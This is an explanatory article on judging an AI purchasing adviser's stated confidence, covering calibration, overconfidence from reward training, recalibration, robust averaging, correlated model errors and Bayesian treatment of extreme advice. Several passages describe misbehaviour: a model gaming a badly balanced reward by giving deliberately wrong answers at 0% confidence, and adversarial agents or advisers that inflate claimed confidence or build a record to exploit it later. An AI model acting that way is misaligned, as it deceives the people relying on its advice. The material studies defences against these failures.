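| Solving open conjectures (Ultra version) | 62% | 10% | Yes, with an AUROC of 0.714 |

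A model's calibration can therefore vary from task to task. A retailer that learns its AI adviser was well calibrated on portraits still doesn't know how often the adviser is right when it says it is "99% sure" of a forecast of umbrella demand.

### How training produces overconfidence

Developers often train reasoning models on questions with checkable answers, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance the same reward as a mistake. A model therefore scores highest by always guessing, and sounding certain doesn't lower its score.

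The reward also distorts the model's internal probabilities. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a decision-making model, says that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while one that always answers A earns 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of answering A toward 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

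Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed this in Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. During this kind of training, its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy improved by less, so it became more overconfident.

Damani and colleagues trained a similar model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. With the plain reward, it answered 63% of them correctly. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, which are the scores a model would get if it stated close to 100% confidence in every answer.

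The training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant seems to have a similar effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training. On exam questions, the training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. One reason may be that human raters prefer confident responses. If they do, Michael and colleagues suggest, training on their ratings will teach a model to sound confident.

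Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the models gave higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. This suggests that a buyer can get a less inflated estimate by pasting a recommendation into the conversation as the buyer's own idea and asking how likely it is to be right. In the experiments, putting the answer in the user's message reduced overconfidence but didn't remove it.

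### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Developers can instead make the reward depend on the stated probability, using a *proper scoring rule*. This is a scoring method under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

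Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p.

If this penalty is used alone, however, a model can reduce it to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prevent this by subtracting the Brier penalty from the ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer. A model that states its true probability of being right, p, then receives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² grows with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

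In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that the Brier penalty must not weigh more than the reward for being right. Suppose a developer makes it four times as heavy. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence brings an average reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, for a total of −0.5. The model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, for a total of 0. Tan and colleagues found that badly balanced rewards can produce this behavior on some questions in ordinary datasets.

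Damani and colleagues compared their reward with the plain reward. The table shows the results on the kind of question used in training and the average across six other datasets.

| | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question: share right | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Same kind of question: ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Same kind of question: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other questions: share right | 53.9% | 56.2% |
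| Other questions: ECE | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other questions: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The ranking ability carried over almost completely to new kinds of questions, but much of the calibration was lost. The expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 is less than half of what the plain reward gave, but it is still large enough to make a stated confidence of 95% unreliable.

Researchers disagree about whether improving calibration reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss, but Ma and colleagues found a noticeable loss when they tested the same method on harder mathematics. Their mathematical explanation is that when a model is overconfident, the changes that most improve accuracy tend to worsen calibration. Their own method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. It cut expected calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, with about the same accuracy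 as ordinary training.

A developer could also train a model to lean towards understating its confidence. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that punish slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, and models trained with them tended to err towards underconfidence. This might suit an adviser whose mistakes would do serious harm. But users cannot retrain a commercial model, so they can only correct its stated confidence afterwards.

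### Correcting the figures afterwards

*Recalibration* replaces a model's stated confidence with the share of past cases in which the model was right when it stated that confidence. If an AI purchasing adviser has given a retailer 50 recommendations with 99% confidence and 40 were right, the retailer treats the next "99%" as 80%.

People with direct access to a model's internal probabilities often recalibrate its confidence by *temperature scaling*, which divides the logarithms of the odds by a constant, called the temperature, chosen to fit past results. On a yes-or-no question, a temperature of 16.5 turns 99% into 57%. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that this temperature lowered the mean confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 97% to 53% on a task where it was right 53% of the time. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong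 ones, barely changed, going from 0.644 to 0.623.

The right correction also varies with the model and the subject. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) fitted temperatures of 8.7 in English and 10.9 in Arabic for a Qwen model, and 3.4 in English and 5.7 in Arabic for a model called Jais. Jais became well calibrated mainly because the correction gave almost every answer about the same confidence, close to the model's overall accuracy. Its AUROC was still 0.60 or lower.

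Recalibrating an AI's stated confidence can change a decision. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that demand will jump to 400 units, and the AI adviser says it is 99% sure of the jump. The buyer's 20% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely the adviser would be to say this if the jump were coming than if it were not. If the buyer takes the 99% at face value, the strength of the evidence is 99 to 1, so the odds become 99 to 4 and the buyer's belief rises to 96%.

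But if such statements have been right only 80% of the time, they are evidence of 4 to 1, which makes the odds 4 to 4 and raises belief to 50%. At 96% belief, the 300 extra units are worth ordering if the profit lost on each unit short is more than about 4% of the cost of an unsold unit. At 50%, the lost profit has to be more than the full cost of an unsold unit.

The step from "right 80% of the time" to "4 to 1" assumes that half of the past claims were true. If 80% of them were true, an adviser could get the same record by agreeing with every claim. Its agreement would then be no evidence, and the buyer's estimate should stay at 20%.

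The calculation also assumes that the adviser's reasons are independent of the buyer's. The buyer might doubt the jump because last year's promotion failed. If the adviser already accounted for that and everything else the buyer knows, the buyer would be counting the failure twice and would do better to adopt the corrected figure of 80%. The same track record can therefore justify a belief of 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on how the past questions arose and what the adviser knew.

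### Recalibration or a flat penalty?

A simpler rule is a flat penalty, which gives less weight to any very confident recommendation, whatever the adviser's record. Recalibration works better when confidence is inflated but still tends to be higher for answers that are more likely to be right. With the conjectures, for example, ignoring every problem with a stated chance of 75% or more would have avoided 13 of the 78 failures but also lost 4 of the 9 successes. Recalibration would have lowered the stated chances to about 24% for those problems and about 7% for the rest, correcting the inflation while still ranking the first group higher.

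If a model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, recalibration assigns every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy, and there is no reason to penalize the confident ones. If a model is wrong more often when its confidence is high, as three models were in Lee's experiment, recalibration itself gives confident answers less weight. So a penalty on confidence can be correct, but the user needs the model's track record to know whether it is.

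The record has to be long enough and come from similar questions, because the same model's stated confidence can be accurate on one subject and 50 points too high on another. Twenty past statements at 99% are enough to expose an adviser that is right only 80% of the time, since it would get all 20 right only about 1% of the time. Confirming that an adviser is right 99% of the time takes a much longer record. A retailer that gets one such recommendation a week would need about 300 in a row without a mistake, or nearly six years, to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1%. Few records will stay relevant that long, because Kim and colleagues' results changed markedly between models released only weeks apart.

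Recalibration's most important assumption is that "99%" means the same today as it did in the adviser's track record. That is reasonable for a model whose overconfidence is a side effect of training. It fails if the adviser chooses its stated confidence to sway the retailer, since a manipulator can build up a good record and then exploit it. A flat penalty on high confidence is no safer, because the adviser can state less confidence. Against such an adviser, the retailer does better to ignore the stated confidence and limit how much the recommendation can change the order.

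## How do robust statistics limit the pull of one extreme value?

Robust statistics is the study of methods that still work when some of the data are wrong. Many of these methods limit how far one bad number can move an average, much as a cap limits how far one recommendation can move an order. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, published in 1964 and reprinted in a 1992 collection, the founding paper of the field.

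Suppose seven forecasting tools estimate that a shop will sell 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 40 umbrellas tomorrow. The mean is 14.7, higher than six of the seven estimates. If the last estimate were 400, the mean would be 66.1.

The *median*, the middle value when the estimates are in order, is 11 in both cases. *Trimming* drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. Without the 9 and the 40, the average is 54/5 = 10.8. *Winsorizing* replaces the extreme values with the nearest values that remain. The 9 becomes 10 and the 40 becomes 12, so the average is 76/7 ≈ 10.86. Changing the 40 to 400 changes neither average.

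Trimming and winsorizing always alter the same number of values, even when nothing looks wrong. The *Huber estimator* alters only values that lie more than a chosen threshold from the estimate. One way to compute it with a threshold of 2 is to start from the median, 11, then lower any value above 13 to 13 and raise any value below 9 to 9. Only the 40 changes, and the new average is 10.86. Centering the limits on this average moves them to 8.86 and 12.86, which gives an average of 10.84. Repeating this step brings the estimate to 10.83, where it stops changing.

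### The Huber loss

The mean is the number that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the data, and the median minimizes the sum of plain distances. The Huber estimator minimizes the sum of a mixture of the two, the *Huber loss*. For a distance r and a threshold k, the loss is

- r²/2 when |r| is at most k,
- k|r| − k²/2 when |r| is more than k.

The second line of the formula continues the curve as a straight line from where the first line stops. The value 40 is 29.17 units from the estimate of 10.83. Half its squared distance is 425, but its Huber loss is only 56.

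The derivative of the loss is the pull of each value on the estimate. It equals r when r is between −k and k, and is clipped to −k or k outside that range. The Huber estimate is the point where the upward and downward pulls are equal. At 10.83, the 9 pulls down by 1.83 and the two 10s by 0.83 each, for a total of 3.5. The two 11s pull up by 0.17 each, the 12 by 1.17 and the 40 by 2, also for a total of 3.5. Without clipping, the 40 would pull up by 29.17.

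The clipped derivative has the same formula as a cap, with the threshold k as the largest allowed shift. The Huber estimate becomes the mean when k is very large and the median when k is close to zero, which is why Huber described his estimators as "intermediaries between sample mean and sample median".

### Influence and breakdown

Hampel introduced two ways to measure how well a method resists bad data. The *influence function* gives the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at a point x. If T(F) is the method's result for data with distribution F, and δₓ is a distribution with all its weight at x, the influence of x is the limit of

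[T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

as ε shrinks to zero. For the mean, this is simply x minus the mean, so it grows without limit. For the Huber estimator, it is the clipped distance divided by the share of the data within the threshold, so it has a maximum.

In the umbrella forecasts, the six ordinary estimates have a mean, median and Huber estimate of 10.5. Adding a seventh estimate of 40 raises the mean by 4.2, and adding 400 instead raises it by 55.6. But no seventh estimate, however large, can raise the Huber estimate by more than 0.33 or the median by more than 0.5.

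The *breakdown point* is the smallest share of the data that somebody would have to corrupt to move the result as far as they liked. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, trace the idea to Hampel's 1968 dissertation and a 1971 paper. With seven values, corrupting one is enough to move the mean any distance, but moving the median that freely takes four. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) notes that the breakdown point cannot exceed one half for any method whose result rises by 5 whenever every value rises by 5. If half the tools say 10 and half say 400, nobody can tell from the numbers alone which half is wrong.

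A method that has not broken down can still give a biased result. Suppose four honest tools return estimates of 9, 10, 10 and 11, and three manipulated ones return 400. The median is 11, the highest of the honest estimates. The error is small because the honest estimates are close together. If they ranged from 100 to 400, the manipulators could push the median to 400.

### The price of protection

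Robust methods lose some precision when every value is good. The last column of the table compares each method's precision with that of the mean, assuming that the tools' errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. (The Huber figure is for large samples.)

| Method | Result with 40 | Result with 400 | Bad values needed to break it | Precision when all values are good |
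|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.7 | 66.1 | 1 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean, one value from each end | 10.80 | 10.80 | 2 | 92% |
| Winsorized mean, one value at each end | 10.86 | 10.86 | 2 | 93% |
| Huber estimate, threshold 2 | 10.83 | 10.83 | 4 | about 99% |
| Median | 11 | 11 | 4 | 68% |

The median of seven good estimates is 68% as precise as their mean, which makes it about as precise as the mean of fewer than five. If the 40 is right, for instance because one tool received a storm warning that the others did not, every robust method in the table gives a worse answer than the mean.

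The Huber estimator looks like the best choice, but it needs a sensible threshold. A threshold of 2 suits these forecasts because the ordinary ones differ by about 1. With a threshold of 20, the estimate would be 13.83, nearly as bad as the mean.

The median distance from the median is a safer basis for the threshold than the standard deviation, which an extreme value inflates. The standard deviation of the seven estimates is 11.2 with the 40 and 147 with the 400, so the extreme estimate is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in both cases. No value in a set of seven can be further from the mean than that, so a rule that rejects anything more than three standard deviations away would never reject anything. The median distance from the median is 1 with either number.

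The same problem arises for a retailer that tightens its cap when a recommendation is "unusual". If it measures that by the standard deviation of past orders, and the adviser has already produced a few huge orders, the next huge order will look fairly normal.

Some methods go further than Huber's and reduce the pull of very distant values to zero. Whether an extreme value should get less weight than a moderately high one depends on what kinds of error are likely, which is a question for probability theory.

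### One adviser and one baseline

These guarantees assume several sources, most of them sound, that don't share the same errors. A retailer with a baseline of 100 units and an AI adviser that recommends 400 has only two numbers. Their mean and median are both 250, and trimming one value from each end leaves nothing. With a Huber threshold of 20, the two numbers pull equally hard in opposite directions from 120 to 380, so every order in that range fits equally well. If one of the two numbers is bad, half of the data are bad, and half is the highest possible breakdown point.

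A 20-unit cap does give a definite answer, 120, because it treats the two numbers differently. If b is the baseline, a the advice and c the cap, the capped order is the number d that minimizes

(d − b)²/2 + c|a − d|.

The plain distance limits how far the advice can pull the order, but the squared term puts no limit on the baseline's influence. If an employee mistypes the baseline as 1,000, an adviser that correctly recommends 400 can only bring the order down to 980. Robust statistics therefore doesn't show that a cap on one adviser is safe, and the retailer needs some other reason to trust the baseline.

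The retailer could come closer to meeting the theory's conditions by collecting more estimates. Last year's sales, the buyer's own guess and a supplier's forecast would help if they are based on different information. Asking more AI models is easier, but it helps much less than adding the same number of independent estimates.

### Why many copies count as few sources

Suppose none of the seven forecasting tools accounts for the closure of a large office nearby, so each estimate is 5 too high. The median, trimmed mean, winsorized mean and Huber estimate would then also be 5 too high. Robust methods limit the effect of one tool's error, but they don't correct an error that all the tools share.

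Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of the error is shared. They asked 15 open-weight models for 2.51 million numerical estimates on 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated. They then averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of the same model on a logarithmic scale. If the copies' errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging 30 copies would have cut a single copy's error by 74% to 79%. The median reduction was actually 1.7%, and no reduction exceeded 5.4%.

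The reason is that a model tends to make nearly the same mistake each time it answers a question. If N estimates have equal variance and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For copies of one model, the typical correlation was 0.906, so 30 copies were worth about 1.1 independent estimates. Between different models it was 0.591, which would make 30 answers worth 1.65. As N grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so adding more models eventually achieves almost nothing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for panels of AI judges.

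Fortuna and Bertalanič also had the copies debate to try to improve their answers. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the shared error had barely changed. A retailer who saw the copies converge on one number would understandably trust it more, even though it was hardly any more accurate. Raising the models' randomness setting changed team error by about 1% at most. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate single model.

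The researchers used models that were small by current standards and turned off their extended reasoning. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may not be independent.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong answers from hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones can therefore make a group better on average while making its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

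*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

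In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct answers.

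Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human readers as correct, and some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But the panel was also worth only about two votes when the models did a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Averages over pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and points out that no method of choosing among their answers can succeed when all the answers are wrong. On open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, all the models were wrong 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs implied. On multiple-choice questions they were almost never all wrong, perhaps because one of them is likely to guess correctly. A sales forecast is more like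 an open-ended question because it has no short list of possible answers.

### Does it help to choose different models?

A retailer might have a second model check the adviser and worry only when the two disagree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both would accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

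p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate lowers it to 4.2%, so in this example greater accuracy helps more than greater variety.

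The correlations in this example come from data from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

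A retailer can detect some mistakes shared by two models without knowing the right answers. It can ask both models whether sales will exceed 300 units and, separately, whether sales will be 300 or fewer. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. But the check misses wrong answers that don't contradict each other, and a competent manipulator would avoid contradictions.

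Choosing models by how they behave may work better than choosing them by developer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts using file compression. Two answers have a similar structure if they shrink much more when compressed together than separately. The researchers then chose groups of five models whose answers differed most by this measure. Under majority vote, these groups gave about one in ten fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

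All of these studies measured honest mistakes. For manipulation, the number of separate parties controlling the sources matters more. If four of the seven umbrella forecasts come from tools built on the same model, whoever controls that model can set the median to any number. Even seven unrelated models can fail together if they all rely on a false sales report that somebody planted online.

### Groups of models with a liar among them

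Unlike a median, a language model can read the reasons behind an answer. Several research groups have used this ability to protect teams of models from bad members, which they call *Byzantine*. In computer science, a Byzantine component is one that may fail in any way, including by sending deliberately false messages. Classical methods for reaching agreement work only if fewer than a third of the components are Byzantine.

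*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reported success with six bad models out of seven. In their method, each model adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. They measured confidence in two ways, by asking the model and by training a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer was right.

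In networks where every model could communicate with every other, using the classifier raised the share of models with the right answer from 14% to 100%, both on arithmetic problems and on judging whether requests were safe to answer. Asking the models for their confidence worked less well. In the same kind of network, it raised accuracy from 70% to 90% on arithmetic but only from 26% to 30% on safety, and in some other networks it made the safety judgments worse.

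However, the six "malicious" models were just weaker models that answered as well as they could and reported their confidence honestly. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions for each task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak models tended to get them wrong. The experiment shows that measured confidence can help a group find its most competent member, but it didn't test members that lie about their confidence.

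In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, a 2026 paper for the ICML conference, Lee, Yun and colleagues tested an adversary that gave a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. Models in Zheng and colleagues' method adopt the most confident answer they see, so one such adversary could mislead the rest in the first round.

In Lee and colleagues' own method, each model scores its neighbors' answers itself and ignores how confident the neighbors claim to be. It then discards up to a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, and reconsiders its answer using the rest. This resembles trimming, except that the model removes answers it judges poor instead of numbers far from the middle, so a surprising answer with a sound argument can survive.

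The table shows how the accuracy of the strong, honest models changed over six rounds when every model could communicate with every other. Each group had seven members, including one adversary in the first four tests and three in the last.

| Test | Strong model | Weighting by claimed confidence | Scoring by the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% to 50% | 81% to 78% |
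| 30 everyday reasoning questions | GPT-5 | 85% to 17% | 83% to 82% |
| 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500) | Qwen3-4B | 68% to 47% | 68% to 72% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% to 0% | 74% to 67% |
| HMMT-25 mathematics contest | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% to 10% | 100% to 93% |

Scoring by the receiver prevented the collapse, but in four of the five tests the strong models would have done slightly better by ignoring the group. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every contest problem alone, and its accuracy fell 7 percentage points when it used answers from three liars. The weak honest models benefited more from the group, improving from 42% to 55% on the 500 mathematics problems.

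The attack relied on claimed confidence, so it isn't evidence against the good results for confidence measured from a model's internal activity. An adviser cannot raise that measurement just by claiming to be sure. But a retailer would need access to the internal activity of the adviser's model, which the vendor of a commercial system may not provide.

Receiver scoring only works if the receiver can tell a good answer from a bad one. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident model may reject correct answers from its neighbors and stay wrong. Their adversary also made little effort to persuade, since it repeated a weak model's mistakes on problems with checkable answers. A manipulator could instead look for the wrong answer that receivers would score highest. This would be easier with a forecast of next month's demand than with a mathematics problem, because nobody can check the forecast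 yet.

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) bases trust on past performance instead. Each model starts with a credibility score, such as 0.5. After each question, a separate AI judge rates the group's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each model contributed to it. The system multiplies each model's credibility score by 1 + (learning rate × contribution × rating). If the learning rate is 0.1 and a model contributed 0.4 to an answer rated −1, its score drops from 0.5 to 0.48. Models with higher scores have more weight in later answers.

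The main tests had three adversaries among five models, which is more than a median can withstand. Giving the credibility scores to the model that combined the answers raised accuracy in nearly every comparison, for example from 65% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5 models on grade-school arithmetic. This is consistent with the limit of one half because the judge's ratings add information from outside the group.

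The method also depends on the quality of the judge. With a much weaker judge, accuracy on the same arithmetic test fell by 54%. Even with the better judge, a simple majority vote beat credibility scoring on arithmetic, partly because the adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer after exchanging messages with the honest models. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that if a judge is good enough to rate the answers reliably, it may make more sense to give it the questions directly.

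At least for routine orders, a retailer can eventually check recommendations against actual sales, which is better than having another AI model judge them. Credibility scores based on those sales would gradually reduce the weight given to a tool that is often wrong or always exaggerates. But a manipulator could still build up a good score and then exploit it. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test that strategy, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated adversaries might escape detection.

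## When does probability theory say to disbelieve an extreme recommendation?

If an AI adviser recommends an order far from the retailer's baseline, either demand is about to be unusual or the adviser has made an unusual mistake. How far the retailer should move toward the advice depends on which of these more often produces extreme recommendations. To calculate this with Bayes' rule, the retailer needs the distribution of the adviser's errors and a *prior*, which is how likely it thought each level of demand was before hearing the advice.

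Suppose both have a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The prior is centered on the baseline b with standard deviation τ, and the adviser's errors average zero with standard deviation σ. After hearing advice a, the retailer's best estimate of demand is

b + (a − b) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

"Best" here means the smallest average squared error. If the baseline is 100 units and both standard deviations are 10, the fraction is one half. Advice to order 120 then raises the estimate to 110, and advice to order 400 raises it to 250. This method, called shrinkage, gives an extreme recommendation the same weight as an ordinary one.

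The weight stays constant because the normal distribution makes large surprises extremely rare. Suppose the advice is six standard deviations from the baseline. A three-standard-deviation surprise in demand combined with an equally large error by the adviser is about 8,100 times as likely as a six-standard-deviation surprise in one and none in the other. The retailer should therefore choose the midpoint between the baseline and the advice, even when the two are absurdly far apart.

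Extremes are much less rare in a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as the Cauchy distribution, where the likelihood of a surprise of size x is proportional to 1/(1 + x²). If demand and errors both follow this distribution, one surprise of 6 is 2.7 times as likely as two surprises of 3. The most likely explanation for very distant advice is then a single large surprise, and the retailer has to work out whether it came from demand or from an error.

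If only the adviser's errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme recommendation is probably an error. As the advice gets more extreme, its weight falls toward zero and the estimate returns to the baseline. If only demand is heavy-tailed, the recommendation probably reflects real demand, and the retailer should follow it almost completely. Dawid (1973), in *Posterior Expectations for Large Observations*, gave conditions for results of this kind, and O'Hagan (1979) extended them.

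O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review the proofs in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, covering cases from a single observation to models with many unknowns. They caution that the theory does not yet cover models as complex as those in everyday use. Gagnon (2021) applies the same idea to regression, using heavy-tailed priors so that the data override an expert's prior opinion when the two conflict. A retailer could likewise use a heavy-tailed prior to let conflicting data override its own baseline.

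If demand and the adviser's errors are equally heavy-tailed, the best estimate is still halfway between the baseline and the advice, but it is a poor guide to what to order. Suppose the baseline is 100 units, the adviser recommends 300, and both demand and errors follow a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10 units. Demand near 100 and demand near 300 are then each about 25 times as likely as demand near 200. An order of 200 would probably be wrong whether demand is unusually high or the adviser has made a large error. This is a good case for escalation, since a few phone calls might show which is true.

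### An adviser that sometimes malfunctions

A more realistic adviser usually works but occasionally produces nonsense. Suppose the retailer's prior and the adviser's ordinary errors both have a standard deviation of 10 units, as before, but 5% of the recommendations are unrelated to demand, perhaps because the software read the wrong spreadsheet column. These recommendations come from a normal distribution centered on the baseline with a standard deviation of 100 units.

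It is easiest to measure distances in steps of 10 units, so that advice to order 140 has a distance of 4. When the adviser works, its advice is demand plus error, and the variance of the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The likelihood of a distance a is then 0.282e^(−a²/4). When it malfunctions, the likelihood is 0.0399e^(−a²/200). The odds that it is working are therefore

(0.95 × 0.282e^(−a²/4)) / (0.05 × 0.0399e^(−a²/200)) ≈ 134e^(−0.245a²).

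At a distance of 4 steps, the odds that the adviser is working are about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. The retailer should move half the distance, or 2 steps, if the adviser is working, and should not move if it isn't. The best shift is the average of these two moves weighted by their probabilities, 0.73 × 2 ≈ 1.45 steps, or 14.5 units.

| Recommended order | Distance | Chance the adviser is working | Best shift | Best estimate |
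|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 | 98% | 0.98 | 109.8 |
| 136 | 3.6 | 85% | 1.53 | 115.3 |
| 140 | 4 | 73% | 1.45 | 114.5 |
| 150 | 5 | 23% | 0.57 | 105.7 |
| 160 | 6 | 2% | 0.06 | 100.6 |

The shift peaks at about 1.5 steps when the distance is about 3.6, so an adviser that knew the rule would aim there. Advice more extreme than that has less effect because it is better evidence of a malfunction than of high demand.

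The exact malfunction rate matters little. At a rate of 5%, a recommendation at a distance of about 4.5 is equally likely to come from a working or a malfunctioning adviser, and cutting the rate to 1% only moves that point to about 5.2. The retailer's view of demand matters much more. If the standard deviation of demand were 30 units instead of 10, a recommendation of 160 would have a 92% chance of coming from a working adviser, and the best shift would be about 50 units instead of less than 1. A retailer that underestimates how much demand can vary will therefore reject good advice.

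### When confidence should count against advice

The same model gives a reason to be suspicious of advice that is both confident and distant. Suppose the adviser claims that its errors have a standard deviation of only 1 unit, and the claim is true except when the adviser malfunctions, which still happens 5% of the time. A recommendation of 120 should now move the order by about 19 units, compared with 10 for the less precise adviser, but a recommendation of 140 should move it by less than 3 units, compared with 14.5.

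A less precise adviser might recommend 140 when demand is 120, which is unusual but believable. A very precise one would recommend 140 only if demand were close to 140, which the retailer thought almost impossible, so a malfunction is the better explanation. High confidence should therefore increase the influence of advice close to the retailer's own estimate and reduce the influence of advice far from it. A rule that penalizes all confident advice would wrongly discount the advice that is close.

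### How well does a flat cap approximate this?

A flat cap cannot reproduce the falling part of the curve. If the retailer moves halfway toward the advice but never by more than 1 step, a recommendation 6 steps from the baseline still moves the order by 1 step, although the best shift is 0.06 steps. The cap still does fairly well on average, because only about 3% of recommendations in this example lie more than 5 steps from the baseline.

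| Rule | Average squared error, in steps² |
|---|---|
| Ignore the adviser | 1.00 |
| Always move halfway | 1.78 |
| Move halfway, but by at most 1.5 steps | 0.62 |
| Move halfway, but by at most 1 step | 0.60 |
| Use the best shift for each distance | 0.55 |

Always moving halfway toward the recommendation is worse than ignoring the adviser, even though the adviser works 95% of the time. Moving halfway but never more than 1 step achieves about 90% of the possible improvement over ignoring the adviser. This result depends on malfunctions being random, and a manipulator would not choose its recommendations at random.

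A flat cap also gives exactly the most probable level of demand when the prior is normal and the adviser's errors have a *double-exponential* distribution, in which the probability of an error falls by the same factor with each additional unit of size. Errors that are normal near zero and double-exponential farther out lead to the Huber loss. The correct cap is τ²/s, where τ is the standard deviation of the prior and s is the average size of the adviser's errors. If τ is 10 units and the adviser misses by 5 units on average, the cap is 100/5 = 20 units. A retailer that is less sure of its own forecast, or has a more accurate adviser, should set a higher cap.

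### Why the best-looking option disappoints

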